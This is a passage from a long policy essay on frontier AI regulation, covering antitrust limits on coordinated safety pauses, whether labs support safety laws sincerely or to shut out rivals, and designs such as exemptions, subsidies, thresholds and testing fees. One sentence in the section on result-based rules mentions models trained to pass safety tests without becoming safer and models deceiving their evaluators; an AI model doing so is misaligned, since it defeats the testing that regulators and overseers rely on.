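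The lawsuit is about harm to customers, but other critics think the labs want to protect themselves from challengers. The Trump administration called the labs' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The article described the request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, not the narrow one in Amodei's essay. Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, accused the companies of wanting "cartel-like policy" in Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

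An exemption that only let the leaders slow down together would give them no power over anyone outside the agreement. The "moat" charge is more convincing if the exemption also let them set standards that customers or governments then imposed on challengers.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have backed a narrower measure on sharing information about threats. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill. Labs that discover a new kind of attack could warn one another without agreeing on release dates. Challengers would benefit if they received those warnings, but they would be more exposed if the leading labs shared them only among themselves.

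### Cooperation without a deal on prices or output

American courts treat some agreements between competitors as automatically illegal, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applied these rules to four ways of pausing development that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed:

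| Type of pause | What the labs promise | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nothing; each decides for itself under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | To stop certain work when any member's model fails a danger test | High; a court may treat it as automatically illegal |
| Shared auditor | Each signs separately with the same auditor, and stops if its own or another lab's model fails | Still significant, but easier to defend |
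| Legal requirement | To obey the law | None from the pause itself |

To make a pause work, labs need firm promises, notifications and penalties for cheating. These also make it legally risky, because they help prove that an agreement exists. A court might not accept safety as a defence. An association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years finding out.

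Much safety cooperation carries far less risk. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's public models. Labs can also share incident reports and develop common tests. Felstead warned that discussions about safety could become illegal if the labs agreed to set a minimum price for their safest models, even to pay for safety research, or to divide customers, with one lab taking businesses and another taking consumers. Sharing future prices or release dates could also help them coordinate without a formal agreement.

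Felstead suggested several ways to protect useful cooperation. One is for Congress to copy a 2015 cybersecurity law that lets companies share information about threats without breaking antitrust law. A draft based on that law would exempt from antitrust law exchanges of information or assistance to reduce risks from frontier models. Its drafters also proposed letting the antitrust agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise allow.

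An existing law on joint research requires courts to judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. But the law excludes agreements to restrict output, so it probably wouldn't cover a pause. Felstead proposed a narrow exception for pauses in response to specific dangers, with a time limit and a transparent process open to review. Such a pause would still be an agreement to limit output, and a challenger or customer would want to know who decided that the danger was real.

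Lawyers disagree about how much new law is necessary. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests. For instance, they can ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a particular plan. The department may decline to answer, and even a favourable reply doesn't prevent a later lawsuit. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, has asked the antitrust agencies for clearer guidance on safety testing and standards.

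A law that required labs to slow down would remove most of the antitrust problem, because obeying it is not a conspiracy. Amodei's November proposal calls for such a law. Legislators, rather than the labs, would then decide whether challengers must slow down too. The labs could still influence that decision, since American law generally lets competitors lobby together, even for rules that would hurt their rivals.

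Antitrust guidance could help challengers cooperate as well. Until December 2024, official guidelines generally presumed that a collaboration was lawful if the partners together held no more than 20% of the market. Felstead noted that such a limit would probably not help frontier labs, but several small developers could easily stay below it. If five of them split the cost of $1 million in testing tools evenly, each would pay $200,000.

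## Can strategic support be told apart from sincere support?

Outsiders cannot observe why a company backs a law, but they can work out which rules a given motive would lead it to want and compare those with the rules it has asked for. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken enough positions since 2023 to make the comparison worthwhile. It gives little support to the idea that either company is mainly trying to keep out startups. It is much less useful for distinguishing fear of the technology from a wish to hold back other large labs.

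### Four motives for backing a rule

A lab might support a safety rule to exclude rivals or raise their costs, or because its leaders sincerely fear the technology. The leaders might also accept a mild rule because they expect a stricter one otherwise. Or they might want to be more careful but feel they can't be unless their competitors have to be careful too.

The two-company market from earlier shows how that last motive works. If neither company runs a safety check, each earns 900. A company that runs the check alone earns 822, and if a law makes both run it, each earns 860. Leaders who cared only about profit would want no checks. Suppose instead that they would give up 50 in profit for each company that runs the check, because an accident at either one would be a disaster. Checking alone is then worth 822 + 50 = 872 to them, which is less than 900, so they don't do it. The law is worth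 860 + 100 = 960, so they support it. If they valued each check at 100, checking alone would be worth 922, and they would do it without a law.

A lab that asks for a safety law but won't act alone may still care about safety, though less than one that acts first. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a suitable standard worked as a commitment device when it covered both the developer and the company adapting its AI, and it did better than a standard that covered only one of them. Those two companies are partners, so the result applies to competing labs only by analogy.

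Strategic and sincere supporters would want different details in a law. A lab trying to exclude challengers needs the law to cover them, so it would want low thresholds, no exemption for small firms and expensive duties, ideally ones it already performs. It would have no strategic reason to support a law that bound it but exempted its rivals.

A lab that sincerely fears dangerous AI would want regulation to cover some small developers too, because a model's danger doesn't depend on who trains it. This lab is hard to tell apart from one trying to exclude rivals when a challenger reaches the frontier, because both would want the challenger regulated. They differ over harmless models, which a sincere lab has no reason to regulate. A sincere lab would also take some precautions before any law required them.

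A lab that backs a mild federal law to head off stricter rules would care most about preempting state law, because otherwise California could pass a harsh law the next year. The lab would be willing to exempt small firms, since the exemption would win votes for the bill and do the lab almost no harm.

A lab that would lose customers if it alone were cautious would want the law to cover every competitor close enough to take them. The law could exempt other companies until they caught up. The lab could also accept state rules stricter than those from Congress, as long as they applied to every company selling in the state.

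| | To exclude rivals | Out of fear | To head off stricter rules | To bind everyone | What the companies have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thresholds** | Low enough to cover the challengers it worries about | Wherever the danger begins, whatever the revenue | Any, if the duties are light | Low enough to cover close competitors | Anthropic backed $500 million revenue thresholds and objected to a lower threshold |
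| **Strictness** | Expensive, preferably matching its own practice | Strict, even beyond its own practice | Close to what it already does | As strict as it would like to be if others had to match it | Anthropic backed light state laws, then proposed a strict federal framework, then drafted a weaker bill. OpenAI asked for licensing and later rejected it |
| **Small firms** | No exemption for possible competitors | Exempt if their models are harmless | Exempt if it helps the law pass | Exempt until they near the frontier | Both backed laws that exempt small firms from most duties |
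| **Preemption** | Yes, if federal law is harder on rivals | No, unless federal law is at least as strong | Yes, above all | National coverage, but states may add to it | OpenAI, Google and Meta sought it. Anthropic opposed a ban on state laws, drafted a bill that overrode many, then retreated |
| **Rules that bind the company itself** | Opposes them if it loses more than its rivals | Accepts them and acts early | Opposes them until something worse is likely | Accepts them if rivals are bound, but does little alone | Anthropic backs the Massachusetts bill, but promised to wait only 14 days on its own. OpenAI opposes the bill |

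### Which observations tell the motives apart

An observation helps identify a lab's motive only if it is more likely under one motive than another. Suppose someone thinks a lab is equally likely to be motivated by a wish to exclude rivals or by fear of AI. They guess that a lab trying to exclude rivals would support an exemption for small firms one time in five, and that a lab afraid of AI would support it three times in five. If the lab then supports the exemption, the odds become three to one in favour of fear. If the lab had only announced that AI is dangerous, which it would do under either motive, the odds would have stayed even.

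Much of the evidence people cite in this argument fits more than one motive. Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 fits four, because the law mostly required what the company already did. The law might have raised a less careful rival's costs, reduced the danger a little, made a harsher law less likely or stopped other labs from cutting back on safety.

The exemptions are more informative. They are evidence against a plan to exclude startups, although the target could still be another incumbent. They also count slightly against fear as the only motive, because a revenue threshold leaves a rich lab with no product almost unregulated, however dangerous its model is. But a frightened company might accept that gap to get a law passed at all. Legislators limit what companies can usefully ask for, so a company's public position never shows exactly what it wants.

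Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts bill is hard to explain as an attempt to head off stricter rules, because the bill is the strictest state proposal to get this far. The broad preemption in Anthropic's own October draft bill is easier to explain that way. The company later retreated from that draft, but the retreat is weaker evidence than the draft itself because it followed public criticism.

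OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 in 2024 is hard to reconcile with the view that it wanted regulation to hurt its rivals. According to Fortune (2024), Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored the bill, argued that it matched safety commitments OpenAI and others had already made voluntarily. If Wiener was right, the bill would have cost OpenAI little and cost less careful developers more. A lab that wanted to exclude rivals should have welcomed such a bill, and so should a lab that wanted safety rules to bind everyone. Either the bill went well beyond the commitments, for instance on liability, or OpenAI preferred promises that it could change later.

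On this evidence, Anthropic's record fits a wish to bind everyone better than it fits the other motives, though a wish to burden less prepared incumbents would produce much the same record. Since 2025, OpenAI has backed modest laws and opposed tougher ones, which looks more like an attempt to head off stricter rules.

### What the founders said before they had products

One way to test whether someone's stated belief is sincere is to check whether they held it before they could profit from it. Amodei was discussing superintelligence in 2013. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, was at OpenAI in January 2020 when he and Hadfield proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) that governments oversee private regulators whose services AI companies would have to buy. They argued that ordinary regulation moved much more slowly than AI and that most existing oversight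 was voluntary. At the time, Anthropic did not exist and OpenAI had not yet begun selling access to its language models.

The technology newsletter Newcomer used this kind of history to defend Anthropic against Sacks. It contrasted the company's long record of worry with Facebook's requests for regulation, which it described as a calculated effort to make legislators responsible for social media's failings.

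Founders' early views are good evidence that they believe AI is dangerous, but poor evidence of why their company wants a particular clause in a bill. A founder who has feared AI for a decade can still ask for a threshold that happens to suit the company. Anthropic's later record is mixed. In 2024 a critic on the forum LessWrong complained in *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?* that the company's communications lead kept warning about overregulation. Anthropic had also joined TechNet, a trade group that opposed SB 1047.

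### Acts that cost money

Costly acts are better evidence of sincerity than statements, but only if they cost more than a cynical company would gain from them. If a delay costs a company $500 million in sales and earns it $600 million in goodwill, a cynical company will delay too. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its six-week training delay, so that delay is weak evidence of sacrifice.

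Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon hurt it more. The company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Department of War also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September.

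A company hoping to profit from a friendly federal regulator would have had good reason to avoid this dispute. The dispute was about how customers use AI, so it isn't evidence of which frontier AI law Anthropic wants, but it does show that the company will sometimes lose business over a principle.

In the same month, Anthropic dropped another costly principle. Its voluntary safety policy had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but a new version published on 24 February removed that commitment and included safety goals that Anthropic itself called nonbinding. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical newsletter article, pointed out that the company raised $30 billion that month. SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, had already lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in 2024 and to 1.7 in 2025.

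A lab that cared about safety above everything else would have kept the promise to pause. Dropping it is equally consistent with being unwilling to be cautious alone and with never having meant to pause. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that in June, Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public days earlier.

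Critics call such warnings "doom marketing", because calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Marketing could explain an alarming blog post, but it is a poor explanation for lobbying to let outside evaluators publish the product's flaws.

### Staff who leave

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. Leaving just before a stock market listing can be expensive, so the resignation is fairly strong evidence that at least some of the fear inside the company is real. It also counts against the company's conduct, because Coxon evidently thought staying was not the way to reduce the danger.

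Employees' fears about AI can also give a lab a commercial motive for caution. A lab that depends on a few hundred researchers has to take their fears seriously to retain them, even if its executives aren't afraid. Outsiders would then see the company act as if its executives were.

Amodei publicly affirmed Coxon's warning. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) argues that denial was no longer possible, because Anthropic already had a draft securities filing that described the same kind of danger.

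### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published that filing, known as an S-1, on 26 October 2026. American companies must file an S-1 before they first sell shares to the public. Investors can sue over material misstatements or omissions in it, so Anthropic had more reason to be accurate there than in a blog post. By Nolan's count, about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages discuss risks to Anthropic's business.

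In passages that Lansing quotes, Anthropic told investors that it had advocated rules that could "slow our growth relative to competitors" and expected to keep doing so. It added that limits on using AI to speed up AI development "would apply to us" and could affect when it releases models. At face value, these passages contradict the accusation that Anthropic backs rules to exclude rivals, because a company doing that would expect to grow faster than its rivals.

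Anthropic's warnings that regulation could hurt it are weaker evidence of sincere support than they look. A company disclosing risks has little reason to mention what might go right, and it is more likely to get into legal trouble by leaving out a danger than by including an unlikely one. Even an executive who hoped a law would ruin smaller rivals could truthfully warn that it might hurt their own company, since legislators often add clauses that a bill's supporters dislike. The warnings still have some value as evidence, because a court might find them misleading if internal documents showed that Anthropic was confident the law would not hurt it.

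*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warned its advocacy could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. The company added that regulators might use its safety disclosures to impose tougher requirements on it than on less open competitors. A company that mainly wanted to avoid government attention would probably have said less in public.

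After a close reading, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic would act alone in accepting evaluators inside the company, but that any slowdown had to cover the whole industry. Mowshowitz described its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and noted its claim that it would lose to rivals if it failed at this. Anthropic is therefore asking for limits on an activity it told investors it depends on. Those limits would hurt Anthropic if they bind, but much less if every close competitor faces them too.

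Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic has an incentive to sound less willing to sacrifice profit when it addresses investors and more willing when it addresses safety advocates, so what it tells either audience may be incomplete.

### Share prices

Share prices could show whom investors expect a rule to help. Researchers who do event studies compare a share's return on the day of some news with the return they would normally expect:

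abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the market doesn't move, and β is how much the share usually moves for each 1% move in the market. If α is zero and β is 1.2, the share should rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. If it rises 3.2% instead, the abnormal return is 2%. If investors thought a strict AI law would protect incumbents, incumbents' shares should show positive abnormal returns when the law becomes more likely, and challengers' shares should show negative ones.

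No published study appears to have tested this for frontier AI laws. The closest, *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, published by the International Monetary Fund, examined share prices around the EU's first proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. Companies with both a larger presence in Europe and faster AI hiring earned higher returns when the proposal came out. That fits the idea that companies well placed to comply can gain from a rule. But the proposal mostly covered particular uses of AI and had no separate duties for developers of frontier models.

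*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) tested whether news about several kinds of AI risk helps explain American share returns, and found that at least some of it does. Coverage peaked mainly when governments or companies announced new rules or safety commitments, so it is hard to tell whether investors were reacting to the danger or to the regulation.

Researchers also had few suitable shares to study. Google and Microsoft earn most of their money outside AI, OpenAI and Anthropic were private when the main state laws passed, and Anthropic's shares have traded for only a few weeks. Even a clear result would show only who benefits from a law, and a company can benefit from a law it supported for other reasons.

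### Why motives are usually mixed

People inside the same company can want the same rule for different reasons, and one person can have several. The experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy* disagreed about why firms support regulation. One believed some companies put public safety first. Another thought people with selfish aims could take over a sincere position, by accident or on purpose. A third suggested large firms back rules when a competitor is doing something unpopular, as has happened with consumer privacy.

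Fear of accidents and the pursuit of profit can also both lead a company to support regulation. Anthropic told investors that any safety incident could badly damage its business, whoever was at fault, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. If an accident at a careless lab would turn the public against all AI companies, even a wholly selfish lab has a reason to want its competitors regulated.

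Anthropic's philosophy makes strategic and sincere support even harder to tell apart. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier. Someone who believes this can sincerely regard Anthropic's commercial success as good for safety, and might in good conscience support a rule that holds back its rivals.

A company's executives add to the effect when they favor profitable safety proposals. Suppose policy staff make 100 proposals, all purely out of concern for safety, and half of them would also increase profits. Executives approve 45 of the 50 profitable proposals and 10 of the 50 costly ones. Of the 55 approved, 82% are profitable. An outsider who noticed this pattern and concluded that the staff were motivated by profit would be wrong.

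Competition between companies works in a similar way. A lab whose caution costs it too much may run out of money or fall behind, and lawmakers are then unlikely to ask its chief executive to testify. The sincere people still running frontier labs therefore tend to be those whose principles did not seriously harm their business. How they act when a principle does threaten the business is more informative. Anthropic's record in such cases includes both the Pentagon refusal and the abandoned pause.

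### The accusers' interests

Investors in AI startups gain from lighter rules, and so do open-weight developers, who would find it hardest to take responsibility for their models after release. Chip makers gain too, since labs that train more slowly buy fewer chips. Nvidia would therefore lose sales if Amodei got the slowdown he now wants. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Amodei seemed to think AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it.

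Wei and colleagues listed Andreessen and his firm, LeCun, then at Meta, and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, among those whose accusations of regulatory capture seem to serve their own interests. Meta and Hugging Face both had a large stake in open-weight models.

Some commentators call this tactic "reverse regulatory capture", meaning that an industry avoids regulation by accusing the regulation's supporters of capture. The accusation works best on people who distrust big companies. These people might otherwise favour strict rules, but could end up opposing a law that most of the industry also opposes. Companies that lobby against rules deserve as much suspicion as those that lobby for them.

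The tests applied to the labs should also apply to their accusers. LeCun argued in 2019 that people had little reason to fear AI would try to seize power, more than three years before Meta released its first Llama model. That is the same kind of evidence as Amodei's early worries, and should count for as much.

Someone who objects to a law only because it hurts startups should drop the objection once the law exempts them. Sacks partly passes this test, because he said some ideas in Anthropic's draft could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. The super PAC Leading the Future does worse, because it first targeted the legislator who wrote New York's RAISE Act, which never covered ordinary startups.

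A self-interested accuser can still be right. Sacks argues that large labs absorb fixed costs more easily, which is a matter of arithmetic and would be true whoever said it. The accuser's interest matters more when an argument depends on a prediction nobody can check, such as how many startups a law would put out of business.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 articles about four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025 and found 249 examples of what they classed as corporate capture. The most common were evasion of existing laws and attempts to control the public story, chiefly with claims that regulation stifles innovation. This suggests the industry's influence has mostly worked against regulation. But Birhane and colleagues chose events at which such arguments were likely, and counting an argument as capture doesn't show that it is false.

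### Safety language used against oversight

Companies can also use safety work itself to resist regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how technical tools that AI companies present as protecting the public help those companies avoid or reshape the law. It builds on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 argument that file-sharing programmers had used code to reduce the burden of copyright law. Yew and Judge add that companies can use technology to influence future laws, much as they use lobbyists.

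Their main example from AI safety is testing models for dangerous abilities. Companies describe these evaluations as rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards, which supports leaving that decision to the companies' own safety policies. They also call the science "nascent", which supports postponing binding rules. OpenAI made the second argument to the US government in 2023, and Amodei made it about SB 1047 in 2024. More research then makes the voluntary system look more credible, while companies can still call the field too young for legislation.

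The same question arises for open-weight developers. In 2021 Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, citing the software's importance to innovation, and the final act included a partial exemption. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions throughout the debate over SB 1047. Yew and Judge noted that "open source" has no settled meaning, so a company can gain from an exemption by applying the label loosely to its own models.

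Yew and Judge's evidence is what companies said and which laws followed, and somebody who honestly thought the tests were immature could have said the same things. They did not claim that the tools fail to protect people, or that companies necessarily misdescribe them. What a company does once the tests improve is better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic went from warning against prescriptive laws in 2024 to asking for mandatory outside testing in 2026. OpenAI moved in the opposite direction on official approval, proposing it in 2023 and calling it disastrous two years later. The argument that the science is immature therefore looks more sincere in Anthropic's case, although by 2026 Anthropic also had more to gain from being the lab best prepared for testing.

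### When motive matters

If legislators already know what a rule does, its supporters' motives don't help them judge it. Scholars differ on whether a harmful rule counts as capture when its supporters meant well. Carpenter and Moss include the industry's intent in their definition, while Wei and colleagues require only that industry influence led to a policy against the public interest. Under the second definition, a lab could capture a regulator by persuading it to adopt a harmful rule that the lab sincerely believed was good.

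Legislators usually have to vote before they know a rule's effects, and they get much of their information from companies. A lab that wants to exclude challengers has reason to understate what a safety test would cost them, while an investor who wants no law has reason to overstate it. Finding out which of them is sincere would take years, if it could be done at all. Legislators can get a cost estimate more quickly from someone with no stake in the answer.

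Motive also affects how long a company's support will last. A company that backs a rule because it is profitable may turn against it when the duties grow or enforcement begins. This is a bigger problem for voluntary promises than for laws. Anthropic removed its pause commitment by publishing a new version of its own policy, but it would have to persuade a legislature to repeal a statute.

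## Which rule designs limit the advantage to incumbents?

Legislators can keep a safety law from shutting out challengers even if they don't know why a lab supports it. They can exempt small companies, pay for their testing, or place the duties on someone else. Most of these choices reduce safety somewhat or require some public money, and companies can find ways around many of them.

### Exemptions and subsidies

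In the entry example used earlier, an incumbent earns 2,025 alone. If a newcomer spends 700 to enter, each company earns 900 from sales. A compliance cost of 250 keeps the newcomer out, because it would lose 50 by entering. A legislature could exempt it, or make it comply and give it a subsidy of 100:

| | Newcomer's profit | Incumbent's profit | Price | Is the newcomer's model checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
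| No law | 200 | 900 | 40 | No |
| Law covers both | None, stays out | 1,775 | 55 | No model |
| Newcomer exempt | 200 | 650 | 40 | No |
| Both covered, taxpayers fund the subsidy | 50 | 650 | 40 | Yes |
| Both covered, incumbent funds the subsidy | 50 | 550 | 40 | Yes |

Exempting the newcomer costs the incumbent 1,125 compared with a law that covers both companies, so a lab that wanted the law in order to exclude challengers would fight the exemption. Buyers gain about 788 from the lower price, but the newcomer spends 700 on a model that does the same job as the incumbent's. With the tax-funded subsidy, buyers, companies and taxpayers together are about 388 worse off than if the newcomer had stayed out. Helping it enter therefore makes sense only if buyers' gains matter more than the incumbent's profit, or if newcomers sometimes build something better than a copy.

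An exemption leaves the newcomer's model unchecked. If that adds a 1% chance of an accident costing 100,000, the expected harm is 1,000, which is more than buyers gain. The subsidy produces the same low price and keeps the check.

Companies can abuse both exemptions and subsidies. An incumbent could invest in a small exempt company and let it do the riskiest work. State laws count the revenue of companies under common control, but a minority stake may not give the investor control. A subsidy can go to companies that don't need it, such as a newcomer that can train its model for 500 and would make a profit of 150 under the law without help.

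Small firms may also have to seek relief from a law after it passes. Roll Call's *Arkansas duo goes to bat for small investment brokers* (2026) describes a bill to spare small brokerage firms from tough audit requirements.

### The cliff at the threshold

Suppose a company just below a size threshold could earn another 240 a year by expanding, but expanding would trigger compliance costs of 250. It would lose 10 by growing, so it stays small, and the incumbent keeps the customers the smaller company would have won.

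A legislature can reduce this effect by splitting the duties into five steps that cost 50 each. If the expansion triggers only one step, the company gains 190 and goes ahead. Each step can still deter a small expansion, since the company would refuse one worth 40. A fee can rise smoothly with revenue, but an audit may be of little use if only half of it is done. Steps reduce safety least if the cheapest and most useful duties, such as reporting incidents, come first.

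*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approving frontier models much as American regulators certify aircraft, in steps that run from simple reporting to full certification. Less risky models could face lighter requirements, with risk judged partly by the developer's history. Considering that history would favour incumbents, because newcomers have none.

Companies can also grow in ways that a training-compute threshold doesn't measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that reasoning models perform better when they use more computing to answer a question. A developer could stop training just below the threshold and spend more on computing afterwards.

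### Thresholds that a regulator can change

A regulator could update the compute threshold as computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. *Certified Safe* would let the regulator move the threshold either way, and describes a tradeoff between raising it to keep the regulator's workload manageable and lowering it to keep dangerous models covered. The paper cites a forecast that training a model with the abilities expected at 10^26 FLOP would cost $1 million by 2028, down from more than $150 million in 2024.

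The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed officials only to raise its thresholds. Officials would have reviewed the thresholds at least every two years and given 180 days' notice of a change, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. As a result, 30 months could pass between one review and the next change. At the eight-month halving rate given earlier, the computing needed for a given ability falls about 13-fold in that time. *Congress moves at tech pace* proposed letting officials lower the compute threshold instead of raising it.

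Lobbyists will target whoever can change the threshold at which a rule applies. If the rule covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and a challenger trains with half of that, an incumbent could gain a lot by persuading one official to lower the threshold enough to cover the challenger. Congress can make this harder by listing the permitted reasons for a change and requiring the regulator to publish its evidence. A long notice period gives a challenger time to prepare, but it also leaves a dangerous model uncovered for longer.

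Using a formula to decide which models a rule covers would leave less to lobby over. One option is to cover only models trained with at least a tenth of the computing used in the largest training run so far. But the regulator would have to know how much computing every leading lab used, and the formula would miss a small model that better methods had made dangerous.

### Who pays for the testing

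A fee based on revenue takes the same share from every company, unlike a flat charge for testing. At 0.01%, a lab with $65 billion in revenue would pay $6.5 million a year, and a challenger with $100 million would pay $10,000. The lab's fee alone would cover six audits at $1 million each.

*Certified Safe* suggests that an AI regulator spend some of the fees it collects on subsidies for small and new developers, and give newcomers more of its attention. Because these measures could ease the burden on newcomers, the paper calls that burden a "shallow challenge". Drug regulation is already partly funded by fees. Companies' fees provided about $2.4 billion of the $4.6 billion that the FDA budgeted for the safety of medical products in 2024, according to the paper.

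That fairly describes the price of an audit, but not the cost of delay. A subsidy for the entire $2.1 million compliance bill of the funded challenger described earlier would cover only 7% of what the company would lose in a 90-day wait.

A deadline for the regulator would help, but it can reduce safety if a model can go on sale whenever officials miss the deadline. America's 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962.

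An agency that depends on fees from five labs may hesitate to upset them. Congress can reduce that risk by setting the fee in law, so that labs cannot bargain over it. Free testing can also be wasteful, because a developer might submit an unfinished model just to find its faults. A small charge for repeat tests would discourage this.

The government could do the testing itself. Khan argues that, with only about five frontier labs, this could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of evaluators. But a testing requirement has little effect if the agency lacks the staff to keep up with new releases. *Certified Safe* reports that only about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government, whereas the American aircraft certification service has more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors and other experts. It mentions getting automated tests from trusted developers as one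 remedy. That would save money, but challengers might have to pass tests their competitors designed.

### Results instead of methods

A law can require a result and let each company choose the cheapest way to achieve it. For example, it could require a model to refuse 99% of requests for help with biological weapons on a secret test. One developer might filter requests, while an open-weight developer could remove dangerous material from the training data. A law that required every developer to monitor its users would exclude open-weight models.

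The result is hard to measure. American rules for commercial rocket launches limit the expected number of casualties to 0.0001. *Certified Safe* explains that nobody can make a comparable calculation for frontier AI, because regulators have no long record of accidents to work from and don't understand the models well. Companies could also train a model to pass the test without making it safer. In some experiments, models have deceived their evaluators.

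In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Mark Thomas (2026) prefers rules about process, partly because they are easier to verify. A regulator would have to repeat much of the auditors' work to check that they had measured results correctly. But rules about process tend to describe what large companies already do. A legislature could list one acceptable method and allow any other that a company can show works equally well. This would give challengers more freedom, although they would have to pay for the proof.

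### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier rules to large companies, regardless of which models they make. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is illustrative. They argue that a high enough threshold would spare startups and reduce the pressure toward market concentration.

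The cliff would also matter less. The full duties in the state laws cost about $2.1 million by the earlier estimate, or 0.2% of $1 billion. Few companies would limit their research to save so little.

This approach can cover dangers that rules about single models miss. For example, a company might let a foreign government steal a new training method, fail to vet its staff, or combine many small models into one powerful system. The company could report on all its work at regular intervals, so nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this approach to banking. A bank's mistake can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it ships because of something its maker does.

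A developer could try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators would easily notice, because so few companies work at the frontier, and banking law already has tests for common control. A developer could also try to avoid the rules by changing how it records AI spending in its accounts. The July FRONTIER Act, which combined spending with compute and revenue thresholds, counted AI spending however a company recorded it, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. A similar law would also need a rule for chips or computing time that a developer gets free from an investor.

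### A dangerous model from a small company

A model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous when its developer has little revenue. Exempting small developers always means accepting some of this risk in return for more competition.

Supporters of exemptions reply that dangerous abilities usually appear first in the most expensive models. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that overseeing the most advanced models shows governments what many more people will soon be able to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that officials who understand AI are scarce and would have less time for the riskiest work if they had to supervise hundreds of companies. Exempt developers must also still obey criminal law, and people they harm can sue them.

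The preview may be short, because at the rates of progress used earlier, a model that costs $140 million to train today would cost about $9 million in two years, which many startups could afford. Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent against catastrophes. Thomas notes that even the large labs may give too little weight to damages they could never pay, and a startup would run out of money much sooner.

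Critics of exemptions want the duties to depend on danger instead of size. They can point to small models such as o1-mini that matched much larger ones. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applied only after a developer found dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for them. People also disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to companies behind the frontier. A separate set of rules could cover a few such companies, but if there are many, governments might have to restrict who can possess powerful models. That would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They say they "do not have any very good answer", though they favour investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

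A legislature could partly satisfy both sides by funding an outside body to briefly test every model above a fairly low threshold, and imposing the heavier duties only if the test finds a danger. Testing 100 models a year would cost $30 million at $300,000 per test, the bottom of the price range given earlier. A brief test would miss some dangers, especially abilities that users add later. But it would cost a startup little, and the developer couldn't avoid the duties by choosing not to test its own model.

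There is a strong case for exempting small companies from paperwork, which does little for safety when a model is weak. It is much harder to justify exempting a frontier model from outside testing on the grounds that its developer has no product yet.

### The developer or the company that adapts its model

Many small companies adapt a large developer's model for hospitals, law firms or banks. A law could put the safety duty on the developer, on the company that adapts the model (the specialist), or on both. Laufer and colleagues modelled this choice. In their analysis, the developer first decides how much to invest in safety and performance. The specialist then decides how much to add, and the two share the revenue.

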